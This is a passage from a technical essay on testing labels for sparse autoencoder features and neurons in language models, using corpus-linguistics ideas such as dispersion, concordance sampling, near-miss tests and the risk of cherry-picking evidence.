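| Names of diseases | Precision | 95% | 94% | 92% | 95% |
| | Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Names of diseases in technical writing | Precision | 95% | 94% | 92% | 95% |
| | Recall | 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Latin and Greek terms | Precision | 95% | 20% | 10% | 87% |
| | Recall | 90% | 19% | 10% | 83% |

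If the feature represents names of diseases, it is concentrated in medical papers because those names are, and the label needs no change. If it represents names of diseases only in technical writing, it does not activate on most disease names in newspapers and novels, so the label needs to include that condition. The language-specific features described earlier also need a condition, because a label that leaves out the language is too broad.

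If the feature represents Latin and Greek terms, the label is wrong. It looks right because 90% of the firings come from medical papers, where most such terms are names of diseases. The overall precision of 87% would satisfy most researchers. A random sample of 30 lines would include only about three from news and novels, which a reader could easily dismiss as noise.

DP can pick out the feature whose label needs a condition if the analyst replaces each part's share of the corpus with its share of the labelled property. The score then measures how far the distribution of the firings differs from that of the diseases. It is close to 0 for the correct label and is 0.39 for the label that needs a condition. However, it is also close to 0 for the wrong label when the diseases are distributed as in the first case, so the score cannot replace reading lines from each part.

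The code contains no disease names, so we can't tell from these counts how the feature would respond to one in code. An empty part is not evidence for or against the label, and a report should show it as empty instead of leaving it out.

### Reporting dispersion with a label

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a short checklist for any paper that reports scores for labels:

- the name, size and domain of the corpus
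- the number of examples and how the researchers chose them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

For the last item, they suggest repeating the evaluation, preferably with new draws, which take little effort to produce and often cause the most problems. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap between top features is less than twice the chance level. Passing both tests shows only that a score is repeatable, and a label that is wrong in the same way every time could still pass.

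The checklist is designed for comparing whole sets of features. A reader who wants to know whether to believe one label needs to see how its evidence is distributed, and a small table is enough for that. This one continues the example of Latin and Greek terms, still with the label "names of diseases":

| Part (1 million tokens each) | Firings | Documents with a firing | Largest share from one document | Lines read | Lines that fit |
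|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 900 | 210 | 4% | 40 | 38 |
| News | 50 | 41 | 6% | 40 | 8 |
| Novels | 50 | 2 | 90% | 40 | 4 |
| Code | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Below it, the analyst would give the range (3 of 4), the DP (0.65, or 0.87 after scaling) and the fit weighted by firings (87%), and say whether duplicates had been removed.

The news row is the reason to change the label, since 32 of its 40 lines do not fit and they come from many different articles. The novels row appears to fit even less well, but 45 of its 50 firings come from one book, so it is almost no evidence about novels in general. If the analyst had merged the two rows, that book would have supplied nearly half of the evidence against the label.

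There is no agreed value of DP above which a feature counts as specialised. Gries says that any cut-off for words is arbitrary at present, and nobody seems to have proposed one for features. Reporting the firings and the fit in each part of the corpus is more useful than labelling a feature as specialised or not, because someone who plans to use the feature on news articles can look at the row for news.

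## Testing a label on new text and on the model

If an analyst writes a label to fit 40 lines, the fact that it fits them is little evidence that the label is right. The label is a hypothesis, and the analyst has to test it on text they didn't use to write it.

Suppose a linguist has concluded from one corpus that things that *set in* are unpleasant. The linguist can then search a second corpus for *set in* and read the lines that don't fit. Some will be irrelevant, such as plaster that has set in a mould, but others may show that the claim is too strong. The linguist can also search for words like "panic" and "frost" and check how often writers say that these things *set in*.

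Both searches can be adapted to features. An analyst can collect new firings and measure the share that fit the label, which is the feature's precision for that label. The analyst can also collect new text that fits the label and measure the share on which the feature fires, which is its recall.

### Gaps that the usual tests miss

Detection and fuzzing both start from passages on which the feature fires. If a scorer accepts 45 of 50 such passages, the label's precision is about 90%. Recall depends on how often text fits the label without activating the feature, but the usual tests draw their non-firing passages at random, and such text is rare among them. Suppose one passage in 1,000 names a disease, and a feature labelled "names of diseases" fires on half of those. The label's recall is 50%, but 100 random non-firing passages have only about a 5% chance of including a disease name that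 the feature misses, so the label will usually get a perfect score.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the simulation score has the same weakness. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five top examples and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of including one and exposing the mistake.

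Huang and colleagues then tested real labels from both sides. They took 300 GPT-2 XL neurons at random from the 1,700 or so that they counted with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those strings fitted the label. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their labels, and 50% of the strings on which they fired fitted. (Huang and colleagues swap the two names, and call the 64% precision and the 50% recall.)

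These 300 labels were supposed to be about the best 0.5% of OpenAI's labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The correlation between a label's simulation score and its performance on the new test was only −0.1, though a correlation is hard to detect when all the labels were chosen for high scores. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as a firing, so some of the stray firings were probably weak, and top examples leave out weak firings.

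### Sensitivity

Recall can be low because the label is too broad or because the feature fails to fire on text like its own examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these causes by testing the feature without its label. They give GPT-4.1 mini 15 short examples on which a feature fires, ten of them top activations, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", one new text might describe a watermelon-eating contest at a birthday party. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

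They applied this to an autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 (6%) fired on five or fewer of their ten new texts, and 23 of those fired on two or fewer. With only ten texts, a feature that really fires on 80% of such texts would fire on five or fewer about 3% of the time. Chance may therefore explain some of the 82, but it can hardly explain the 23.

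To check whether GPT-4.1 mini's texts resembled the feature's examples, people rated 102 texts for how similar they were to those examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 texts that had failed seemed unrelated. The raters could have overlooked a subtle condition that all the real examples met, but if so, a reader writing a label from those examples would probably overlook it too.

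The 6% failure rate applies to fairly easy features. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fired on nearly all their examples when the examples were shortened. This excluded rare features and those that depend on distant context, which could well have a higher failure rate.

In an early trial, the researchers added an automatic label to the prompt alongside the examples, and the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they suspect that the labels were sometimes too general. Comparing texts modelled on a feature's examples with texts written from its label can help an analyst tell whether the problem is in the label or the feature. If the feature fires on 90% of the texts modelled on examples but only 40% of those written from the label, the label is too broad and a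 narrower one should help. If it fires on 40% of both, the problem is in the feature, and adding a warning to the label is more useful than rewording it.

### How neighbouring features divide a concept

One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general one would otherwise cover. For example, a mathematics feature may fire on geometry and calculus but not on algebra, because a separate algebra feature fires there instead.

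The penalty on activation encourages this. Suppose the model's activity on a passage about algebra is the sum of two perpendicular parts, each of length 1, one for mathematics in general and one for algebra in particular. If each part has its own feature, both features have an activation of 1 and the total is 2. An autoencoder could instead learn an algebra feature that points halfway between the two parts. That feature alone reproduces the activity with an activation of √2, or about 1.4, as long as the mathematics feature stays at zero. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is smaller, so training favours a mathematics feature that is inactive on passages about algebra.

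Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Absorption would produce this pattern, since a larger autoencoder has more features for specific cases, which can activate in place of a general one, but the experiment does not show that absorption was the cause.

In a case study for *DECODE*, a tool for checking feature labels, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe two features of Gemma 2 9B. One fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other fires on "state". Each label is accurate for the words its feature fires on, and only a comparison of the two features shows that the first covers every "sta" word except "state". An expert who used the tool judged this boundary arbitrary. It may exist simply because "state" is common enough to have its own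 feature, but the label "words beginning with 'sta'" is still wrong about "state".

Before concluding that a concept has a gap, an analyst should run the missed texts through the whole autoencoder and see which other features fire on them. If one neighbouring feature fires on nearly all of them, the two features need labels that mention each other.

### Near misses

To catch an over-broad label, a researcher needs non-firing text that resembles the firing text. Machine-learning researchers call such examples hard negatives. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a passage about tax law is an easy negative that almost any label will exclude. "The bus stop", "can't stop" and "don't leave" are much harder, and each tests a different part of the label.

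*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) selects close negatives of this kind by similarity and reports that they falsify labels more effectively. It concludes that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to miss a feature's multiple meanings. This agrees with the evidence that balanced tests hardly penalise broad labels, since an explainer has little incentive to write narrow labels if the test contains nothing close to the boundary.

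The model reads from left to right, so a near miss tests what activates a feature only if it differs at or before the token where the feature fires. The invented feature from the earlier concordance fires on "into", so changing "the firm sank into debt" to "the firm sank into profit" would not test why it fires there. "The spoon sank into the honey" would test whether the feature depends on the kind of thing that sinks.

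Near misses can also be made by adding words to unrelated text. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that researchers had chosen because they were more active when a model reasons. Such features might be responding to phrases that accompany reasoning, so Ma, Liang and colleagues insert the suspect tokens into other text. They also have a language model look for counterexamples. If "let me check that" activated a supposed reasoning feature in the middle of a cake recipe, the simpler label, that the feature responds to such phrases, would be the better one.

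Hard negatives are deliberately unrepresentative, so the error rate on them is a poor estimate of the error rate on ordinary text. A label that accepts 30 of 50 near misses is clearly too broad, but how much this matters depends on how common near misses are in real text, which has to be checked by searching it.

### Labels as search patterns

Searching for text that fits a label is hard when the label is vague. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It isn't clear whether that label covers mozzarella, lasagne or both. Huang and colleagues suggested that a formal language might work better than English for explanations.

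The semantic regexes that Boggust and colleagues later designed are in this spirit. One feature had a prose label about "the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events". As a pattern, it is just the string "54", which any program can look up. For the "stop" feature, a pattern in their notation could be:

```
([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]
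```

A corpus linguist would write much the same query. The next table shows how an analyst could use the results. Its counts are invented and assume a corpus of 10 million tokens in which the feature fires 400 times.

| Pattern | Matches | Matches where the feature fires | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 5,000 | 396 | 99% | 8% |
| "don't stop" | 260 | 250 | 63% | 96% |
| "don't stop" or "won't stop" | 410 | 390 | 98% | 95% |

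The third pattern is clearly the best, and the search also finds its exceptions, which are 20 matches where the feature doesn't fire and 10 firings that the pattern misses. If six of those firings were on "stop" after "can't", the analyst would add "can't" to the pattern, search again, and compare the numbers to see whether the revision was an improvement. Linguists refine queries the same way.

Only part of the notation is this easy to search for. An exact string needs no judgement, and a lexeme needs only a list of its word forms. But a field such as "colour" needs a list of colour words or a language model to recognise them, and a context such as "politics" almost always needs a model. The result then depends on how the model classifies the text, as it would with a prose label.

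In tests on 100 features per layer from three autoencoders, Boggust and colleagues showed statistically that patterns were no worse than prose on clarity, which depends on whether text written from the label activates the feature. For scores based on recognising passages that activate the feature, they showed this for only some of the autoencoders. The evidence that patterns can replace prose is therefore strongest for clarity, which resembles recall. Both kinds of label were written from top examples, so neither could take account of exceptions. A language model that wrote a pattern, searched with it and revised it after reading the misses might do better, but nobody seems to have measured this.

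### Three experts and 16,384 features

When a label fails, the cause may be the explainer or the feature. Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help people decide which. Three interpretability researchers used it on every feature of an autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the tool shows 20 examples, five from each quarter of the activation range, along with labels from three language models and three scores for each label.

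Each expert spent about two hours and gave a final verdict on roughly 100 of the 16,384 features. A classifier trained on the expert's judgements then classified the rest.

| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels explain the feature well | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| The feature's examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| The labels miss a pattern in the form of words | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
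| The labels miss a pattern in the context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split a concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three put about half the features in the first group and blamed most failures on the features. If they are right, better explainers would fix only a small share of bad labels.

The individual verdicts are much less reliable than this agreement suggests. To check them, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 assessed the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand, and the researcher decided the final answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those answers across the five groups, each expert's complete set of verdicts scored between 0.37 and 0.41. Pooling all three sets raised the score to 0.62. The experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29, so most of the error came from extending about 100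 judgements to thousands of features. The 233 features are also harder than average, because the tool is designed to show people doubtful cases.

A rule based only on the automatic scores and the similarity between features identified 10% of the incoherent features and classified 58% of them as well explained. The experts' results identified 67% to 87% of the incoherent features. A label can evidently score well even when a careful reader sees no pattern in the examples.

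A careful reader can also accept a label wrongly. One expert read the word "missing" in the suggested labels before looking at a feature's examples, found few matches, and later accepted the label after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues suspect that the suggestion influenced the expert. Checking whether the feature fires on new text, such as "no data available" or "the file is lost", could have settled whether the label was right. Another expert asked for a box for typing in sentences to see whether the feature responds.

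Some features make sense mainly through their effect on the output, so a lack of pattern in the examples doesn't prove that a feature is noise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such features might need their own category.

### Natural and designed text

Sentences that an analyst types in are designed stimuli. They can separate things that usually occur together in natural text. Earlier, three accounts of one feature all fitted the label "names of diseases" in medical papers. A few designed passages would distinguish them:

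| Passage | If it represents disease names | If only in technical writing | If Latin and Greek terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chickenpox" in a news report | fires | does not fire | does not fire |
| "chickenpox" in a medical paper | fires | fires | does not fire |
| "pneumonia" in a news report | fires | does not fire | fires |
| "Quercus robur" in a botany paper | does not fire | does not fire | fires |

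Whoever writes a test passage also chooses everything in it besides the item being tested, and those choices can affect the result. If every news report in the test is about a school, the feature's response may depend on schools. Natural text isn't shaped by the tester's choices, but the tester also can't control what appears alongside the item.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) tries to combine the advantages of both. It studies how single neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on computer code, respond to 188 elements of the programming language Python. For each element, a program writes two sets of prompts. In set A, the element has its normal role, as when "for" begins a loop. In set B, the same word appears in another role, such as inside a comment or a name. The program samples everything else, including variable names, nesting and neighbouring statements, at the rates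 found in 253,398 real Python files. It also tries to give A and B the same mix of neighbouring statements, so that only the role differs.

A third set, C, contains ordinary code and shows how much each neuron usually varies. If μ and σ are a neuron's mean and standard deviation on C at a given kind of position, an activation x becomes z = (x − μ)/σ, and the neuron's response to the element is

response = (mean z over A) − (mean z over B)

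A response of 2 means that the role raises the neuron's activity by two of its ordinary standard deviations beyond the effect of the word alone. Wilam also generates the whole collection twice, and the two sets of results have a median similarity of 0.986, where 1 means identical.

The method can reveal a distinction that a word search would hide. Wilam compared the 5% of neurons that responded most to "for" as a loop with the 5% that responded most to "for" inside a comprehension, a compact way of building a list. The two sets shared only about a quarter of their neurons, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% for two draws of the same element, so the model represents the two uses of "for" largely differently.

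But the design fell short on the most difficult point, which was matching neighbouring statements. These could be matched for eight elements, and the share of prompts with a given neighbour was supposed to differ by no more than 0.15 between A and B. The largest difference exceeded this limit for all eight, ranging from 0.19 to 0.68. Correcting the difference for the element "for" changed the responses about three times as much as generating a new set of prompts did. Changing the rates at which the program drew the surroundings also changed the responses, by a median of 2.3 times as much as a new set of prompts did. These results, which Wilam reports, suggest that anyone who designs sentences by hand without measuring what else differs is likely to do worse.

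The study concerns neurons and code, and its method can test only concepts that someone has already named. An analyst studying a feature might use natural text to form the label and estimate how often it fits, then use designed text to find which part of a recurring pattern makes the feature fire.

### What text cannot show

Even a label with perfect precision and recall describes only when a feature fires, not whether the model uses the feature or for what purpose. Huang and colleagues express this as the difference between information a model encodes and information it uses.

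The researchers tested the labels by moving neuron activity from one input to another. A model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their labels worked about as often as swapping random neurons, though numbers were a partial exception. Swapping neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words worked far more often, so correlation was a better guide to the model here than the written labels. No single neuron was enough to change an answer, so the result doesn't show that each label was false.

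#### Random controls

A control with random parts can show how much of a label's success depends on what the model or the autoencoder learned. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* used random directions as a control and found that they looked as meaningful as neurons. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that training found a special unit of the model. The label may still be correct, since a random direction can respond quite consistently to a certain kind of text, but the model may not use that direction.

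Randomising the language model instead tests how much of a result comes from the input and the architecture. Wilam gave his prompts to an untrained copy of OpenCoder. A simple classifier could tell sets A and B apart with 65% accuracy from the main stream of activity and 80% from the neurons, where guessing would give 50%. With the trained model, it was right almost every time. In the untrained model, however, the strongest neurons overlapped by only 28% when he drew new prompts, compared with 84% at the first training checkpoint. Feature analysts could likewise train an autoencoder on an untrained model, label its features in the usual way, and report the label scores beside those from the trained model.

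#### Descriptions from outputs and weights

Another approach is to describe a unit by its effect on the model's output rather than by what activates it. The simplest such description is a list of the tokens that the unit promotes.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) extend this to neurons that mix several meanings. They search near a neuron's weights for directions that strongly affect a few tokens and barely affect the rest. After finding one, they hide its main tokens and search again, up to 50 times. A language model describes each direction and combines the descriptions into one for the neuron. In head-to-head comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, these combined descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on the neuron's top examples.

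This is the clearest case of a weight-based description outperforming an example-based one, probably because a neuron's top examples may all come from one of its meanings and miss the others. But the language model also saw text that matched each direction, so the descriptions were not based on weights alone. The advantage may be smaller for SAE features, which training has already partly separated.

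A label can also come from a feature's direction, without any examples. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert the direction into a language model's activity and train the model's later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can describe features it has not seen before, including those of separately trained autoencoders. Its labels are still hypotheses, which an analyst can test on text like any others.

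Some features have jobs that neither their examples nor their promoted tokens would reveal. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Yiting Liu and Zhi-Hong Deng look for them in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query for the token receiving information and a key for each token that might supply it. The better a query matches a key, the more information moves. If feature i is active at the receiving token and feature j at the supplying one, their contribution to the match is

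s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

where q_i and k_j are the features' directions after the head's query and key weights have transformed them, and d is the length of those lists of numbers. The calculation requires no text. It picks out features whose queries match very few keys, and others whose keys attract many queries.

The researchers checked these predictions by setting such features to zero on real passages. Removing a feature with a specialised query changed the attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature, depending on the model and layer. Removing a feature with attractive keys changed it 9 to 37 times as much. A concordance cannot reveal this effect, because it shows where a feature fires, not which later tokens draw on those places.

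The same study found that the best kind of description depends on the feature's layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers correspond to input tokens and hardly at all to output tokens, and the reverse is true in late layers. A list of promoted tokens would therefore be of little use for describing an early feature, even one with an obvious trigger.

#### The limits of switching a feature off

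Researchers can test whether a feature matters by setting it to zero, which is called ablation. This test can mislead when features cancel each other. Suppose one feature adds p + q to the model's activity and another adds p − q, where p and q are directions in that activity. Their sum is 2p. Removing the first feature leaves p − q, which contains a −q that was not in the sum. The model's predictions may get much worse because the −q is no longer cancelled, even if the first feature represents nothing important.

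*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that this happens in practice. In many models, most of the variation in activity lies along one direction, and each training run can rebuild that direction from a different set of features that partly cancel out. The researchers ranked features by how much damage ablating them caused. In five of ten models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second autoencoder trained on the same data, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In the two Gemma models, where that direction is less dominant, the top features reappeared more consistently than the rest. Before drawing conclusions from a large effect, an analyst can check whether the feature reappears in another training run.

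Testing thousands of features by ablation also produces false positives. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) proposes a procedure that limits the share of false discoveries and lets researchers stop collecting data at any point. Benchmarks can be as unstable as label scores, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) advises against using two measures from the standard suite.

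Weights also have limits as evidence. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, finds that a model component's contribution depends about equally on its weights and on when it fires. Its output weights alone narrow the possible tokens to about a seventh of the vocabulary. He studied the model's own components, not SAE features, but a feature's effect also depends on what else is active when it fires. To describe what the "into" feature does, it would be safer to take the concordance lines on which it fires, switch it off in each, and record which predictions change.

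## Whether these methods reduce cherry-picking

A label can pass every test on new text and still mislead readers, because the tests do not show how many other features, labels or corpora the researcher tried first. Cherry-picking means presenting the cases that suit a claim and leaving out the rest. It need not be dishonest, since someone who looks through a hundred features will remember the clear ones best and probably put those in the paper.

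Corpus methods limit cherry-picking of examples fairly well, but they hardly affect which features are chosen. They also require further decisions, which an analyst can unknowingly make in a way that favours one result.

### Five choices

A researcher makes at least five choices on the way to a published label, and each of them leaves room for cherry-picking.

| Choice | What constrains it | What remains free |
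|---|---|---|
| Which features to show | A random draw from all features | Which features are eligible, and how many draws to make |
| Which examples to read | Random sampling, or sampling by band with weights | The window, and the number and limits of the bands |
| Which label to give | Precision and recall on new text | How many labels to try, and how generously to read each one |
| Which corpus to use | Dispersion scores, and repeating the work on other corpora | Which corpora to try, and how to divide them |
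| Which measure and cut-off to use | Settings fixed in advance | The settings themselves |

Corpus linguistics methods help least with choosing which features to study. Researchers apply sampling schemes, association measures and dispersion scores after choosing a feature, so these methods cannot correct a biased choice. Linguists have the same difficulty with search terms. Marchi (2024), in *Evaluating corpus & discourse work*, calls it "preemptive cherry-picking" to study a selection of words without giving a convincing reason for choosing them. Her objection is that nobody can tell whether the resulting analysis is sound. The same objection applies to a paper that discusses ten striking features without explaining how they were chosen.

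An analyst can raise a label's precision score without rewording the label, by deciding what it covers after seeing the lines. For example, the precision of the label "infection" depends on whether a computer virus counts as one. It is safer to write down how borderline cases will be counted before reading the lines.

### Illustrations and general claims

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked easily analysed features for their most detailed study, those for Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew. They offer these as an "existence proof", evidence that an autoencoder can find features that have one specific meaning and do not correspond to any single neuron, which a few good cases are enough to establish.

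Even among these four features, the correlation between a feature's activation and the program's test for that kind of text varies. It is high for DNA and Arabic, but only 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The team thinks the base64 figure is low mostly because the test also accepts hexadecimal numbers, which have their own feature. If the paper had described only the DNA and Arabic features, readers would have had a more favorable view of the method.

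Hand-picked examples, however many there are, cannot show that most features have a clear meaning. If only 2% of the autoencoder's 4,096 features were clear, the team could still have filled a paper with 80 excellent examples. A random sample lets an analyst estimate the share of clear features. If 30 of 40 randomly drawn features are clear, the true share is probably between 59% and 87%.

Bricken and colleagues therefore assess the typical feature separately, using the blinded scoring in which features did far better than neurons. They first exclude the features that never fired and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. This seems reasonable, but it means the result describes only the remaining 89% of features.

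They also had Claude judge which output tokens each feature promotes, using a label written from text that activated the feature. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This gap is much smaller than the one in the blinded scores, and a reader who saw only the four chosen features would not have predicted either result.

Researchers do not always separate the two kinds of claim. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), 29 researchers reviewed the field and wrote that people had often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and that few evaluated their methods on tasks they had not cherry-picked. They warned that this could push the field towards methods that work only in the best cases.

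### The same dispute in discourse analysis

Linguists have argued about cherry-picking since at least the 1990s, mostly over critical discourse analysis, which studies how texts express and maintain power. Its practitioners usually read a small number of texts closely. Henry Widdowson, a British linguist, complained that in their work "interpretation in support of belief takes precedence over analysis in support of theory" (quoted in Stubbs 1997, *Whorf's Children*). In later work, he gave the standard version of the charge, which is that an analyst can select unusual texts, or unusual features of a text, to prove a point decided in advance.

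Stubbs was more sympathetic and thought that many of the observations were correct, but that analysts needed to compare their texts with large corpora to show it. He also pointed out a subtler problem in a study of how the British media portrayed poverty. The editors chose ten days in 1991 before knowing what the news would be, which made the sample more or less random. But they also said they wanted ordinary coverage, and Stubbs took this to imply that they would have rejected those days if a major event had put poverty in the headlines.

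A random sample is no longer random if the researcher can reject it and draw another. Suppose that half of all features have a clear meaning. Ten random features will include at least eight clear ones about 5% of the time. If a researcher draws five sets of ten and publishes the best, the chance rises to about 25%, and the researcher can still truthfully say that the features were randomly drawn. Publishing the first draw, whatever it contains, prevents this.

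Corpus linguists offered their methods as an answer to Widdowson. An analyst who counts every occurrence of a word in millions of words of text has less opportunity to choose convenient passages, and frequent patterns show up whether or not the analyst expected them. *Picking the right cherries?* (Baker and Levon, 2015) sets out this argument and asks whether a larger corpus does guard against cherry-picking. If it does, analysts working separately on the same question should reach similar conclusions.

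### What separate analysts found

The first experiment of this kind produced the sharpest disagreement. In *If on a Winter's Night Two Researchers…*, Marchi and Taylor (2009) each analysed nearly 23 million words from four British newspapers and two broadcasters to find out how journalists talk about themselves, each other and their profession. They used the same software and had worked together before. One concluded that journalists are prone to talking about themselves, while the other concluded that they always talk about some other group of newsmakers instead.

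The two researchers reached different conclusions partly because they searched for different words. The first examined the collocates of "journalism" and found writers discussing the future, ethics and failings of their trade. The second relied on phrases such as "the media", "Fleet Street" and "the press pack", which journalists mostly use to criticise others. Both patterns are in the corpus, and each researcher could have supported either conclusion with dozens of lines from it.

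Marchi and Taylor add that their results might be closer than they look. The first researcher also noticed that journalists avoid responsibility for the news, for example by writing that a story "hit the headlines" as if no journalist had put it there. This is compatible with journalists criticising "the media" from the outside. But if the same two reports can count as either a conflict or an agreement, any figure for how often analysts agree depends heavily on who compares their reports.

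For *Does Britain need any more foreign doctors?* (2015), Paul Baker gave five analysts a corpus of newspaper articles about foreign doctors and compared their reports. According to Baker and Levon, about a quarter of the findings appeared in at least three of the five reports, while about two-thirds each appeared in only one. The shared findings were mostly about frequent patterns, such as portrayals of the doctors as incompetent or as speaking poor English. The other findings tended to be about rarer patterns.

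These proportions suggest that some patterns were much easier to find than others. If analysts had been equally likely to notice every pattern, that likelihood would have to be about 17% for two-thirds of the findings to be made by only one analyst each. At least three analysts would then share only about 6% of the findings, but the actual share was four times as high. A single analyst can therefore probably be trusted to find the main pattern in a corpus, but is likely to miss many of the smaller ones. If explainers behave similarly, one label is reasonable evidence of a feature's most common use, but poor evidence that the feature has no other uses.

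Baker and Levon tested the argument about corpus size more directly. They collected about 44 million words of newspaper articles that mentioned masculinity or certain groups of men, and asked how the British press represented six of those groups, such as working-class men and Asian men. Baker analysed the whole corpus by computer, examining up to 40 of the strongest collocates for each group. Levon closely read 51 articles. They worked separately for three weeks, and each wrote a report of about 3,000 words.

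The two reports did not contradict each other. About ten of the roughly 34 findings in their summary appear in both reports, and the rest are split fairly evenly between them. Both analysts found, for instance, that articles often presented black men as criminals and white men as victims of unfair exclusion.

For each newspaper, Baker and Levon chose the article that mentioned each group most often, which is much like taking the passages with a feature's highest activations. This makes their comparison especially relevant to features. They acknowledge that choosing the 51 articles this way is a form of cherry-picking, and that articles mainly about a group might describe it differently from articles that mention it in passing. The sample does seem to have exaggerated one pattern. Levon found many descriptions of middle-class men as unfairly excluded or overlooked, but Baker found them relatively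 rare in the corpus as a whole.

However, Baker had all the text and still missed some of what was in it. Levon noticed that some articles contrasted the violent image of black and Asian men with a respectable, successful one, but Baker's collocates revealed only the violent image. Levon also found descriptions that writers implied without stating. For example, a woman praised her middle-class boyfriend for being direct, which implied that the upper-class men she used to date were not. A list of collocates would be unlikely to reveal this.

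The corpus also gave Baker a lot of patterns to choose from, many of them unsurprising. He and Levon admit that an analyst has to decide which to report by what seems surprising or troubling, or by what readers will find interesting. Computers had removed much of the choice of evidence, but people still had to decide which findings to report. An analyst with 200 collocates for one feature has to make the same kind of selection.

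These experiments involved two, five and two analysts, so they are a weak basis for any precise estimate. Baker and Levon also differed in method, data and training, so it is impossible to say what caused the differences between their findings. Bednarek, Schweinberger and Lee (2024) review four studies of this kind in *Corpus-based discourse analysis* and also find a lot of individual variation and mostly complementary results.

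None of the experiments had a correct answer to compare with the reports, so disagreement did not show who was wrong. Marchi and Taylor point out that two researchers who agree may be equally wrong. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can test some claims by running the model. If two analysts disagree about whether a feature responds to disease names or to Latin terms, they can check whether it fires on "chickenpox". This settles disputes about where a feature fires, but not about which of its patterns to report.

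Two explainers that read the same ten top activations for a feature can easily agree on a label that fits only those ten. In the tests by van der Ben and colleagues, detection scores stayed fairly stable when the explainer changed, but not when the examples did, so a second set of examples is probably more useful than a second explainer. Marchi and Taylor observe that researchers can vary the data as well as the analyst, and that Sinclair's habit of reading one random batch of lines after another is a small-scale version of this.

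### How the methods create new choices

Measuring collocation involves many more decisions than reading ten lines and writing a label. An analyst who considers five association measures, four window sizes, three minimum counts and four corpora can produce 240 ranked lists of words for a single feature. Each list is defensible, so an analyst who hopes to find "debt" near the top has many to choose from.

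Most of the lists overlap, so they give fewer than 240 independent chances of a lucky result. But even if they give only ten, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to support a worthless label, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Choices that look purely technical can have large effects. Marchi describes a study of change over time in which comparing consecutive months gave completely different keywords from comparing consecutive seasons. She also warns that reviewers will be suspicious of an analyst who keeps the top 100 keywords, or the software's default settings, without giving a reason. One merit of defaults, though, is that the analyst did not choose them to suit the result.

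Reading many sets of examples creates the same risk as trying many settings. When Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of ten random sentences, both readers saw a pattern in 14% of them. If that rate holds, the chance that at least one of 25 random sets seems to have a pattern is

1 − (1 − 0.14)^25 = 0.98

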